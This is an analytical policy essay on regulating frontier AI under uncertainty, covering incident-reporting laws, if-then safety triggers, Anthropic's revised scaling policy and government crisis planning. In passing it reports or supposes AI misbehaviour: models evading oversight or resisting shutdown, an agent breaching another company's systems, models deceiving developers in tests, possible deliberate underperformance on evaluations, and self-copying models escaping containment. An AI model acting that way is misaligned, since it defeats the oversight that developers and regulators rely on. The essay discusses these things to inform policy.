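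Suppose a government can adopt a rule now or wait another year. Let *p* be the chance that the rule fits the danger, *a* the share of the harm that a fitting rule averts, *q* the chance of the harm in a given year, *H* the size of the harm and *M* the yearly cost of a rule that doesn't fit. Adopting the rule now is better if:

*p* × *a* × *q* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *M*

The left side is the harm the government can expect to avert in the year, and the right side is the expected cost of imposing a useless rule.

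The numbers in this example are invented. Let *p* be 0.4, *a* be 0.5, *H* be $1,000 billion and *M* be $5 billion. If *q*, the yearly chance of harm, is 1%, the rule averts an expected $2 billion in harm and costs an expected $3 billion, so the government should wait. If *q* is 3%, the rule averts $6 billion at the same cost, so the government should act. The break-even point is 1.5%. Two officials who agree on everything else could therefore reach opposite conclusions if one puts *q* at 1% and the other at 3%. Nobody can currently estimate the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe that precisely.

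The cost of a badly designed safety rule is also hard to estimate. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, claims that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Nearly all of this would be extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure rests on the group's own assumptions. The figure also covers state AI laws of every kind, so it gives little idea of what a single bad safety rule would cost.

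The formula leaves out what the government might learn by waiting. Suppose that a year of good evidence would raise *p* from 0.4 to 0.7, and that *q* is 3%. The original rule has a net benefit of $3 billion a year, and the better-informed rule has a net benefit of $9 billion. Over three years, the choices compare as follows, in billions of dollars:

| Choice | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
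| Adopt now and never correct the rule | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Wait a year, learn, then adopt | 0 | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Adopt now and correct the rule after a year | 3 | 9 | 9 | 21 |
| Wait a year, learn nothing, then adopt | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 |

With these numbers, waiting is the best choice only if the year produces useful evidence and the early rule would be hard to correct. If the government can easily amend the rule, starting now is better. If nobody gathers evidence during the year, waiting is the worst choice.

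The calculation assumes that a fitting rule costs nothing, which favours acting, and that a rule will be just as easy to adopt next year, which favours waiting. Collingridge would have disputed the second assumption. The calculation also treats the harm as a sum of money. If the harm were human extinction or a permanent loss of control over AI, no figure for *H* would be convincing, and many people would refuse even a small chance of it whatever the rule cost.

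### Laws that gather evidence

Waiting helps only if officials learn something in the meantime, so a serious case for it includes laws that make companies disclose what they know. An article in Transformer took a similar position during the debate over SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The article argued that the law should make companies write safety plans and follow them, but that it was premature to require particular safeguards because nobody knew enough about which dangerous capabilities to look for, how to test for them or how to reduce the risk. California largely followed this approach a year later with SB 53.

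Two state laws and two federal bills now take this approach:

| Law or bill | What developers must disclose | Time limit for reporting a serious incident | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | safety plans, reports on new models, serious incidents | 15 days | in force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | safety plans, reports on new models, risks from internal use, serious incidents | 72 hours | applies from 1 January 2027 |
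| FRONTIER Act (federal bill) | much the same as New York, plus yearly independent audits | 72 hours | not passed; a sponsor is rewriting it |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (federal bill) | dangerous behaviour and capabilities, stolen models, near misses | 7 days | not passed; sent to committee in June 2026 |

California's SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. A similar law in Illinois, SB 315, takes effect at the start of 2027 and adds independent audits. California and New York use the same thresholds for computing power and revenue, but according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, New York's law covers only models with some connection to the state, while California's has no such explicit limit.

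New York opened a registration portal on 10 November, and large developers must register by 1 January. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) explains that a company's 72 hours to report an incident start when it concludes that one has happened or learns facts that would reasonably lead it to think so. A company therefore can't delay its report by putting off that conclusion. Members of the public can also report suspected incidents.

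Large developers must also send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally every three months. This closes an important gap, because OpenAI had not released the model behind the Hugging Face breach in July, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). But the penalties are small, with a maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, while the companies subject to the heavier duties have revenues above $500 million a year. Much will depend on the state attorney general's new AI enforcement unit, which National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* dates to 17 November.

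The FRONTIER Act would bring most of these duties into federal law, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation for each day it continues. As introduced in July, it would also have overridden closely related state laws, including those of California, New York and Illinois, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which works on AI auditing, supported the bill but asked Congress to keep state laws in force until their federal replacements were ready, in a statement on Capitol Releases. The federal duty to publish a safety plan would start at least a year after the bill became law, so officials could lose a year of evidence if the state laws lapsed on the day it passed.

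Lori Trahan, the bill's Democratic co-author, published a new outline on 19 November that would let stricter state laws stand, but she has not yet released the text. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new version would widen incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when companies use AI systems to build new models with little human involvement. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, has not signed on to the changes.

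The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a US House bill from Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require less paperwork but a wider range of warnings. Developers would have to tell the Commerce Department about models that try to evade oversight or resist shutdown, and about abilities that could help people mount serious cyberattacks or build biological weapons. They would also have to report near misses that only luck kept from becoming serious. These reports are especially valuable to a government waiting for evidence, because they can reveal a danger before anyone is hurt.

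Two of the bill's exceptions could weaken it. One excludes behaviour that appears only in a test designed to provoke it, if the model is not in public use and the behaviour does not indicate how it would act in public use. This spares companies from reporting every successful safety test. But the Hugging Face breach began in an internal test that encouraged models to find and exploit security flaws, so a developer might argue that it didn't have to report a similar breach. That argument should fail once an agent has broken into another company's systems, and the bill would be better if it made this explicit.

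The other exception bars any government from using a report to regulate the developer that sent it, although officials could still act against a risk to national security or public safety. Some protection is reasonable because people report more when they don't expect punishment. American pilots who report their own mistakes to a confidential NASA system have had limited immunity from penalties since the 1970s, but aviation officials can still use what they learn to change the rules for everyone. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, so almost any rule based on a report would regulate the company that sent it. If the exception is read broadly, the bill would require developers to report the evidence that supporters of waiting ask for, but prevent legislators from acting on much of it.

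Both federal bills will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends in early January. Democrats will then control both chambers, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) warns that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

Some opponents of AI regulation also resist disclosure. A Republican bill in Utah, HB 286, would have required large developers to publish safety plans, report incidents within 15 days and let whistleblowers sue, but it would not have limited what they could build. The White House told the state senate's leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), and the bill died in the Senate. The administration wants a single national standard, which is a legitimate reason to oppose state laws.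 But until Congress passes one, blocking disclosure in the states leaves officials with less evidence, which undermines the case for waiting.

### When the evidence is the harm

Critics of waiting reply that the decisive evidence may be the catastrophe itself. The Transformer article points out that nobody wants to see proof that AI can cause a disaster, just as nobody wants first-hand evidence of nuclear winter. It also raises the concern that legislation might take another 24 months after a warning. If preparation took thirty months, the invented 3% yearly chance of harm would mean about a 7% chance that the harm happened while the government was still preparing.

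The strength of this reply depends on the danger. Some large failures follow smaller ones that people can learn from. The Hugging Face breach was harmful, but it gave companies and governments a warning early enough to respond. Incident reporting works well for dangers like this, but it is much less useful against an engineered pandemic, where the first clear incident could kill a very large number of people.

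Tests can sometimes provide evidence before any harm occurs, but the evidence is often inconclusive. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. A government that insisted on proof would have had to keep waiting, even though the companies thought the risk was serious enough to act on.

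Supporters of waiting therefore need to explain what evidence would be enough. The Transformer article challenges people who call for "evidence-based" policy to do this, and suggests that those who won't simply want to prevent regulation. That may be unfair to some of them, since it is hard to specify in advance what would show that a new kind of system is dangerous. But without an answer, companies don't know what to measure, and officials can't tell when the waiting should end.

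## The case for commitments that take effect on a trigger

People who expect dangerous AI within a year and people who doubt it will ever arrive can still agree on what should happen if it does. If-then commitments rely on this agreement. Until a model reaches a specified capability, developers pay for testing and preparation but not for the safeguards themselves. Companies also know from the trigger what to measure.

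Holden Karnofsky helped develop the idea in 2023 with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and explained it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank. He is not neutral, because he is married to Anthropic's president, as he disclosed in a companion paper, *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024), and he has since joined the company.

### One commitment in detail

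Karnofsky's main example is a model that could replace an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons.

The capability that triggers a commitment has to be specific enough to test. In one proposal, the test case is a person with a college education, about $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. The commitment applies if the model's advice would give that person a substantial chance (say, more than 10%) of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. Without figures like these, two honest testers could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

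Researchers can give volunteers safe laboratory tasks about as difficult as building and releasing a weapon, which would be the most direct test but can't be run, and compare those who have the model's help with those who don't. Such studies are slow and expensive, so most developers begin with written questions about biology and chemistry. Easy questions help screen out models that are unlikely to be good advisers, but a model may pass them and still be a poor adviser. Karnofsky therefore proposes "limit evals", the hardest tests that are practical to run within about a year. If a model passes one, the developer should assume that it may have the capability.

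The commitment requires two safeguards. One must reliably prevent even determined users from getting the dangerous advice, and the other must make it very unlikely that terrorists obtain the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. The first is not enough alone because anyone who has the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing. A team of testers checks the first safeguard by trying to get around it, and the developer can rely on it only if they fail.

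At least under a voluntary commitment, the developer runs the tests, judges the results and pays for the safeguards, so it has an interest in finding that its model is below the threshold. Some companies involve their boards or plan outside audits. Karnofsky thinks long-run success will probably depend on qualified outside auditors and regulation.

If the safeguards don't exist yet, the commitment bars the developer from deploying the model or even storing it. In practice, the developer has to pause development when tests show that a model is getting close to the trigger. Like a technology-forcing rule, this gives the developer a strong reason to create the missing safeguard, but the developer loses little if the capability never appears. The commitment is harder on developers who publish their weights, because no current safeguard reliably survives publication. For them, it could amount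 to a ban on releasing such models openly.

Karnofsky says the approach suits sudden catastrophes that safeguards can prevent. It is poorly suited to harm that builds up through many small incidents, where governments may do better to watch for problems and respond to them.

### How good the test has to be

An immediate duty protects people even if nobody notices the danger coming, whereas a trigger protects them only if the test works.

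Suppose a model that would cause $1,000 billion of harm has a 3% chance of appearing each year. Safeguards would halve the harm and cost $5 billion a year. Requiring them immediately averts an expected $15 billion of harm a year, for a net benefit of $10 billion.

Now suppose that the safeguards apply only when a test detects the danger, and that the test gives a false alarm in 10% of the years when there is none. If the test catches 90% of real dangers in time, the conditional rule averts $13.5 billion at an expected cost of about $0.6 billion, for a net benefit of $12.9 billion. If it catches only 60%, the net benefit falls to $8.4 billion, which is worse than requiring the safeguards immediately. The two policies break even when the test catches about 71%.

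These numbers are invented, but they show that the case for a trigger depends heavily on the quality of the test. The example also applies only if the safeguards are ready when the test detects the danger. If developers need another two years to build them, the trigger gives much less protection unless it also stops deployment in the meantime.

### Writing a trigger into law

Governments already use triggers outside AI. A 1970 US law requires a state to pay extra weeks of unemployment benefits when the unemployment rate among its insured workers averages at least 5% over thirteen weeks and is at least 120% of the average for the same period in the previous two years. Congress set this rule in advance, so the extra payments can start during a recession without a new law. An AI statute could similarly include a duty that takes effect only when a regulator makes a particular finding about a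 model.

Unemployment statistics existed long before that law. For AI, legislators may have to pass a statute before anyone has settled on the test, but they can delegate the details of the test to an agency. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission within two weeks and meet extra duties on testing, security and incident reporting. The Commission can change the threshold unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. Changing it this way is much faster than passing a new law, but it gives officials a lot of influence over who has to comply.

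Computing power is easy to measure, and a developer can predict before training whether its model will cross a threshold based on it. But it is only a rough guide to danger. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), a study of how the state might regulate advanced models, points out that most risks vary continuously while thresholds draw sharp boundaries. Legislators can reduce the problem by using two thresholds, one for computing power that determines which developers have to run tests, and one for test results that determines which of those developers need safeguards.

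A duty that depends on a trigger can stay dormant for bad reasons, such as an agency never approving a test. A backstop date addresses this by bringing the duty into force on a fixed day even if the condition has not been met. In 2025 the European Commission proposed combining a readiness trigger with backstop dates for high-risk AI, but legislators dropped the trigger and kept fixed dates. A backstop works best when companies could comply by that date, because if the safeguard still doesn't exist, they will face a rule they cannot meet.

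An expiry clause ends a measure unless somebody renews it. In 1994, Congress banned many semi-automatic weapons for ten years, and the ban ended in 2004 because Congress did not renew it. Legislators could apply an expiry clause to the whole statute or only to each finding against a developer. Applying it only to each finding seems better for AI, because a restriction could lapse without removing the government's power to impose another. A review clause is weaker, since officials can review a rule and leave it unchanged.

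The trigger can be an incident rather than a test result, as it mostly is in bills on emergency shutdown. Incidents are easier to recognise, but waiting for one may mean acting too late to prevent serious harm.

### Agreeing on responses in advance

In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024) extended the same idea to policy as a whole. They proposed a blueprint that would pair conditions that might arise, including new model capabilities and demonstrated harms, with possible government responses. Researchers who disagreed about the chance of a large AI-assisted cyberattack could still work out what governments should do if one became likely.

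The proposal has four milestones: a list of risks, research on how much AI adds to each one, a list of possible policies, and finally the blueprint. Researchers, companies and other groups would meet to develop the plan. Under the proposal, governments would need strong evidence of risk before adopting policies that would be hard to reverse.

Casper and colleagues called the milestones "unworkably vague" and argued that existing reports might already satisfy them. This is a fair criticism of a short proposal that fills in none of the conditions or responses. Karnofsky's tripwires, his term for capabilities that should trigger safeguards, show what some of the entries might look like:

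| Condition | Possible test | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| A model can guide a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon | Novices attempt safe tasks of similar difficulty with its help | Block the advice reliably and protect the weights |
| A model greatly speeds up the discovery of serious software flaws | Security researchers use it and compare their results with their usual rate | Find out whether it helps attackers more than defenders before releasing it widely |
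| A model makes political persuasion much cheaper | Randomised trials compare it with advertising or canvassing | Review its effects, then restrict this use or allow it for everyone |
| A model greatly speeds up AI research | Developers track the pace of progress or give it real research tasks | Protect the weights from foreign spies and plan for models that pursue their own goals |

The response needs as much thought as the condition that triggers it, as the persuasion entry shows. If most developers prohibited political persuasion, people willing to break the rules might gain an advantage, so wider access could sometimes be safer.

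The blueprint could also cover harms that don't fit Karnofsky's commitments well. For example, a rise in small frauds could trigger new duties for banks even if no single model had crossed a dangerous threshold. But a list of candidate responses is not binding, so a legislature would still have to choose one, name the official who decides whether the condition has been met, and fund the work.

### A trigger for AI that automates AI research

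The last row of the table is the hardest to put into law. Karnofsky estimated in 2024 that each leading AI company had at most a few hundred people on its top research teams. A model that could do their work might be equivalent to adding hundreds of thousands of researchers. New capabilities could then arrive before developers had safeguards for them, and a small lead could grow much larger.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the three main developers' thresholds for acceleration in AI progress, which are worded differently. OpenAI's threshold is a generational improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic's is a doubling of the rate of progress, if automation could plausibly be responsible for much of it. Google DeepMind's is progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates", without a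 number.

Anterola and colleagues propose a common trigger of five times the earlier rate of progress for at least three months. Three months at that speed produce fifteen months of ordinary progress, a gain of twelve months. Anthropic's threshold, a year at double speed, also gains twelve months, so the trigger roughly matches it as well as OpenAI's threshold.

To measure progress, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. The rate of progress is the difference between two models' scores divided by the time between their releases:

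*r* = (*C*₂ − *C*₁) / (*t*₂ − *t*₁)

The trigger is met if *r* is at least five times the baseline rate, *r*₀, and the releases are at least three months apart. Both models must come from the same company, and each must have set a new high score for that company.

The trigger was tested on Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. The model scored 161 on Anthropic's own version of the index, compared with 145 for a model released 134 days earlier, a gain of about 43.6 points a year. Two earlier Claude models give a baseline of 16.4 points a year, so the rate of progress was about 2.7 times the baseline, which did not meet the trigger.

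A ratio of 2.7 is still higher than the doubling in Anthropic's threshold. Whether Mythos Preview crossed that threshold depends on whether four and a half months is long enough and whether AI caused the improvement, and the index can't show either. A company might instead have improved its models by spending more on computing power. Anterola and colleagues reply that unusually rapid progress may justify extra precautions whatever the cause, because it leaves less time to prepare for other risks.

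A company could also avoid the trigger by delaying an announcement. Suppose its new model scores 21 points higher after 91 days. Progress is then 5.1 times the baseline, which meets the trigger. If the company waits another 30 days to announce the model, the ratio falls to 3.9, which does not. The law should therefore use the date on which training finished, which requires access to the company's records.

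A statute based on this trigger could work as follows:

1. Large developers tell a regulator when they finish training a new top model, including one for internal use, and let it run the tests.
2. The regulator tests every model under the same conditions and calculates the ratio.
3. At three times the baseline, the developer must submit plans for protecting the weights and detecting models that work against their instructions.
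4. At five times the baseline, the regulator issues a finding. The developer may keep its existing products on sale but may not use the new model for AI research without close human supervision until an auditor confirms that the safeguards work.
5. The developer can appeal, and the finding lapses after six months unless the regulator renews it on new evidence.

The warning level and the six-month period are only illustrations. Legislators would have to decide how strong the safeguards in step 4 must be. Karnofsky thinks models of this kind should ideally be secure even against well-resourced spy agencies. According to Anthropic (2026), RAND describes its highest security standard, meant to stop the most capable of these agencies, as "currently not possible". Requiring that standard would keep the restriction in place until somebody invented better security, while requiring less would mean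 accepting some risk of theft.

Lori Trahan's new outline for the FRONTIER Act uses a simpler condition, which is met when a company builds new models with little human involvement. Officials could apply it before any acceleration appeared in the scores, but they would need to define how little involvement meets the condition.

### Different thresholds and private tests

Companies that make similar promises can have very different obligations. Anterola and colleagues cite a METR review of twelve companies' safety policies, which found that nine set capability thresholds, nine set conditions for stopping deployment and eight for stopping development. Amazon's threshold, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* reproduces, bars public deployment without appropriate safeguards, while Karnofsky's example would bar even storing the model.

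The differences mattered in April 2026. In a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the whole attack in 2 of 10 attempts, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. OpenAI classified its model as "High" risk for cybersecurity and introduced safeguards under its policy. Anthropic's policy contained no cybersecurity threshold, so Mythos Preview's stronger result triggered no requirements under it. Anthropic voluntarily limited the model to selected organisations.

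Outsiders often can't check a company's verdict because it relies on private tests. Anterola and colleagues think a shared minimum, with a standard test for it, would partly fix this. For cybersecurity, they propose requiring enhanced safeguards once a model can complete the simulated attack at all within a fixed computing budget. Outside testers can already run such a test.

Their rule is less robust than they suggest. To avoid relying on one lucky attempt, they require the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero. But with the method they chose, a single success always puts it above zero. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has about a 40% chance of triggering the rule in 10 attempts and a 79% chance in 30. Developers should therefore not be able to choose the number of attempts.

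Auditors also learn little about safeguards from a capability test. The same model is more dangerous if anyone can use it than if only vetted customers can. To check a company's claims about vetting, auditors would need to know how often the company accepts false identities, how often users get around its monitoring and how well it protects the weights. Anterola and colleagues describe their cybersecurity minimum as verifiable but not yet enforceable, because no regulator can compel such audits and punish developers who miss a shared standard.

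Legislators could not set a similar minimum for biological weapons. No single available test covers the whole process, has the trust of several organisations and is still difficult enough for the newest models. A common threshold is realistic for some risks now, but legislators who wanted one for biology would first have to fund research to develop a suitable test.

### Disagreement over whether a model has crossed the line

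Even a developer with full access to its own model may not know whether the model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic describes a "zone of ambiguity" for biological risks. Its models pass most of the quick tests, so it can't argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. By the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available.

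A numerical threshold doesn't necessarily make it clear when a commitment should take effect. In Anthropic's trials, Claude Opus 4 multiplied experts' scores for planning a biological attack by 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just below a preset warning level of 2. Evaluators then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. Anterola and colleagues point out that the trials were small and that Anthropic gave no confidence intervals, so these differences could be noise. Opus 4.6 might also have recognised the test and held back.

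Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg studied a related problem in laboratory games about climate tipping points, publishing the results in 2012 and 2014. Players could pay into a common pool, and everyone lost money if the total stayed below a threshold. Most groups paid enough when players knew the threshold, but cooperation collapsed when they knew only that it lay within a wide range. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made little difference. In the later experiments, cooperation was much more common when the range was narrow.

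AI developers are similarly tempted to go a little further when nobody knows where the danger begins. But a legislature can set and announce a legal threshold, even if the real danger starts somewhere else. This makes the rule clearer, though developers and officials may still disagree about the test result. The experiments tested whether people would contribute small sums of money, so they are only indirect evidence about such disputes.

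A practical answer is to decide in advance what happens when the evidence is unclear. The law could require safeguards unless the developer shows that its model is below the threshold, and let an independent regulator judge the evidence. In 2025, OpenAI took this precautionary approach to biological risks with GPT-5, as did Anthropic with Claude Opus 4.

This approach produces more false alarms. In the earlier calculation, raising the false-alarm rate from 10% to 30% would reduce the net benefit from $12.9 billion to $11.9 billion, which is still more than an immediate duty achieves. The result would be different if each false alarm stopped an important product for months.

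Some advocates of a pause ask which triggers people would have written several years ago, and argue that companies should behave as if they had accepted them. In 2020, someone might have called for a pause if a model deceived its developers or pretended to share their goals. Researchers have since seen models do something close to this in tests. The exercise is a good check on whether people are relaxing their triggers as models get close to meeting them. But an old trigger may have been a bad one, and Karnofsky warned in 2024 that many tests and safeguards of the time could look ill-conceived within a year or two.

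### Anthropic's promise to pause

Companies may also abandon a commitment when it becomes expensive. The most important example is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, because it was the first prominent set of if-then commitments and other developers adopted similar ones.

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It defined AI Safety Levels, with stricter safeguards for more capable models. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, the promise covered deployment as well as development.

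Anthropic hoped the policy would pressure its own staff to build safeguards and would encourage other companies to adopt similar policies. It also expected that some safeguards for the most capable models would be difficult or impossible for one company to provide. It hoped that by the time models needed these safeguards, governments would recognise the danger and help.

The promise was never unconditional. Version 2.0, from October 2024, allowed Anthropic to consider weaker safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent protection and created a serious risk. Karnofsky had recommended a similar "escape clause" so that careful developers would not have to stop while careless ones went ahead.

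The policy produced some of the intended work. Anthropic built filters to block dangerous requests and answers about chemical and biological weapons, and activated its third level of safeguards in May 2025. It later said the costs had been reasonable. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of the first version. According to GovAI, these frameworks also influenced the laws in California and New York and the EU's rules.

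On 24 February 2026, Anthropic released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which removed the commitment to pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic now separates the safeguards it plans to adopt whatever others do from those it recommends for the whole industry. It publishes a safety roadmap of goals it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared", and a risk report every three to six months. Outside experts must review the reports in certain circumstances.

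Anthropic gave three main reasons. Its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous, which weakened its case that others should act. The US government had moved towards competitiveness and economic growth and had made little progress on safety. And the highest safeguards might be impossible without help from other companies and governments. Anthropic wrote that it could have defined those safeguards to make compliance easy, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

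Anthropic also gave competition as a reason. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) quotes the company's argument that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Firstpost reports that the company also cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments. Some concluded that safety promises from any AI company were worthless. Many now expected Anthropic to make some effort on safety, but not to let it seriously interfere with its business.

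The strongest defence of Anthropic's policy change is competition. A pause by one company does little good if a less careful rival releases a similar model a month later, and the careful company may lose its influence over the industry. Anthropic also changed the policy openly, when it could have kept the old wording and quietly interpreted it more loosely. But the risk of careless competitors was already obvious in 2023. A promise to pause is most valuable when pausing would hurt the company, and employees, customers and officials may have relied on this one. Anthropic changed the policy before reaching the levels that would have required the hardest safeguards, so nobody knows whether it would have paused.

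The episode is good evidence that a company can't reliably bind itself with a policy it is free to rewrite. Anthropic kept the commitment while the safeguards were manageable and removed it when the next ones looked much harder. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more revisions by 8 July 2026. Such promises still have some value, because the policy led to safeguards that the company might otherwise have built later or not at all.

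The episode is much weaker evidence about legal commitments. A law would also apply to Anthropic's domestic competitors, which would remove much of the company's reason for withdrawing. A company also can't repeal a law by publishing a new version of its policy. But a national law would not stop foreign developers, and a legislature can give in to the same pressures, as Congress did when it postponed its emission limits for cars. Regulators would also face the same ambiguous tests and missing safeguards.

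Much depends on who writes the commitment. An article in Transformer distinguished three options: let companies make voluntary promises, require them to write and follow their own plans, or have the government write the commitments. The article preferred the second option, and California chose a version of it in SB 53, which penalises a large developer for failing to follow its own safety framework but not for missing a shared standard.

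SB 53 had been in force for almost two months when Anthropic dropped its promise, but it did not prevent the change, partly because Anthropic complies with the law through a separate document. Even a company that changes its official framework under SB 53 only has to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A stronger law could let developers improve their safeguards immediately but require several months' notice before they weaken them, and forbid any weakening once tests show that a model is close to a threshold. Developers might respond by promising less in the first place, so the law would also need a minimum that they could not remove.

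## The case for building response capacity before choosing the rules

A conditional duty also needs government officials who can act on it. They have to check the developer's test results, order the safeguards, notice if the developer ignores the order, and manage the consequences if the safeguards fail. Mengesha and colleagues point out that developers' thresholds and the new reporting laws both leave this work unspecified. People who want capacity first would make the government able to do this work before it settles on its main rules.

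A team that can test frontier models could enforce a technology-forcing duty, check companies' disclosures or judge whether a model has crossed a threshold. Creating the team should also do less harm if it proves to be a mistake. An unnecessary team wastes some government salaries, while a mistaken ban or licensing system can hold up an entire industry.

Building regulatory capacity first leaves the choice of rules open. A government with a good testing team can still decide on a ban, a licence or no further rules, and it will know more when it decides. This is a better argument for starting with capacity than the one in *Radical Optionality*, a policy proposal that recommends raising regulatory capacity quickly without creating significant barriers to innovation. The proposal argues that if governments accept that transformative AI may arrive in the near or medium term, the stakes are so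 high that almost anything that slightly improves the outcome is worthwhile. The same reasoning would justify a ban, if a ban slightly improved the odds.

### Planning without a forecast

Planners face deep uncertainty when they don't know, or can't agree on, how likely the possible outcomes are or how their own actions would affect them. A fire insurer has an easier problem because its records show roughly how many houses will burn, even though it can't tell which ones. Nobody has such records for advanced AI, and according to Mengesha and colleagues, experts' estimates of when it will arrive differ by orders of magnitude.

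Governments usually rank risks by likelihood and impact and prepare for the ones at the top. When the likelihoods are guesses, so is the ranking, and official registers have misjudged important risks before. In 2003 Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND described an alternative in which planners test each option against many possible futures, prefer options that do reasonably well in most of them, and adjust their plans as they learn more.

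American bank regulators did something similar in 2009 when they tested whether the 19 largest bank holding companies could survive a recession worse than most forecasters expected. They found that ten needed about $75 billion of extra capital in total. The regulators could learn which banks were too weak for such a recession without predicting that it would happen.

Capability-based planning applies the same idea to what a government must be able to do. The US Defense Department adopted this approach in 2001, when it began to plan around how an enemy might fight rather than who the enemy would be or where the war would happen.

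The United Kingdom now uses a version of it for civil emergencies. Its National Capabilities Assessment supplements the government's ranking of risks by testing whether the country could respond to them. The Cabinet Office, which coordinates the British government's work, led the 2026 assessment. It covered all 23 national response capabilities, and for the first time reviewers deliberately looked for weaknesses in the assessment itself.

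The British national risk register treats AI as a chronic risk, meaning a long-term pressure rather than a sudden emergency. Mengesha and colleagues therefore regard the capabilities assessment as Britain's only current way to prepare for an acute AI crisis. They found no department responsible for working out which capabilities such a crisis would require, and their method is meant to identify them.

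### From scenarios to a list of capabilities

Mengesha and colleagues begin with four kinds of crisis. For each kind, they choose three questions with two possible answers each, which they call binary axes, and look for a scenario to match each of the eight combinations of answers.

| Kind of crisis | First axis | Second axis | Third axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control over AI | Do a few actors or many have the AI? | Is the harm tangible or intangible? | Has AI begun to improve itself repeatedly? |
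| Concentration of power | Does somebody intend the outcome? | Does the actor have authority to use AI this way? | Does the AI act without human approval? |
| Biological attack or accident | Does somebody intend the outcome? | Does the actor have authority to use AI this way? | Do a few actors or many have the AI? |
| Cyberattack or accident | Does somebody intend the outcome? | Do a few actors or many have the AI? | Does the AI act without human approval? |

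For loss of control, one combination might be a single laboratory's self-improving model damaging a power grid, and the opposite might be thousands of ordinary agents making decisions that people gradually lose the ability to reverse. A planner who just listed the most frightening scenarios would probably miss the second.

The axes guard against that habit. When the US government drew up 15 national planning scenarios in the 2000s, 12 of them concerned terrorism, and the list of capabilities officials derived from them was also weighted toward terrorism. The axes can't remove bias altogether, because somebody has to choose them, but other people can see the choice and dispute it. The AI library is also incomplete. A full set would contain 32 scenarios, but the paper counts 28 in one place and 29 in another.

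The team then lists 65 capabilities a government might need. Each one is a function applied to a target. For example, "contain × deployment" is the ability to cut off AI systems already in use. Other functions include detecting a problem and restoring services afterwards, and other targets include models, computing power and infrastructure. This format keeps out vague entries like "resilience".

### Rating a capability

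A rater takes one capability and one scenario and answers three yes-or-no questions, or gates:

- **Applicable (*A*):** does the scenario create a need for the capability?
- **Deployable (*D*):** could a competent government use it in time without specific preparation?
- **Necessary (*N*):** would the response fail without it?

The rater also gives two scores from 1 to 3. Effectiveness (*E*) runs from no noticeable difference to changing the course of the crisis. Externalities (*X*) measure the damage the response itself does. A 1 means using the capability takes only money and effort, and a 3 means harm that lasts for years or affects people who faced little of the original danger.

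Timing can change all of these answers. Cutting off a model's servers may work before the model has copied itself elsewhere but fail an hour later. Raters therefore go through the scenario step by step and stop at the first moment when the need exists, a well-meaning government would agree to act, and the action could still reach its target. They judge effectiveness, necessity and externalities at that moment.

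Planners can then apply different decision rules to the same ratings. For the no-regret rule, Mengesha and colleagues count the scenarios in which a capability applies, is at least partly effective and does no severe damage:

no-regret count = number of scenarios with *A* = 1, *E* ≥ 2 and *X* ≤ 2

The table below works this out for three capabilities and four scenarios, with invented scores. A dash means that the capability doesn't apply.

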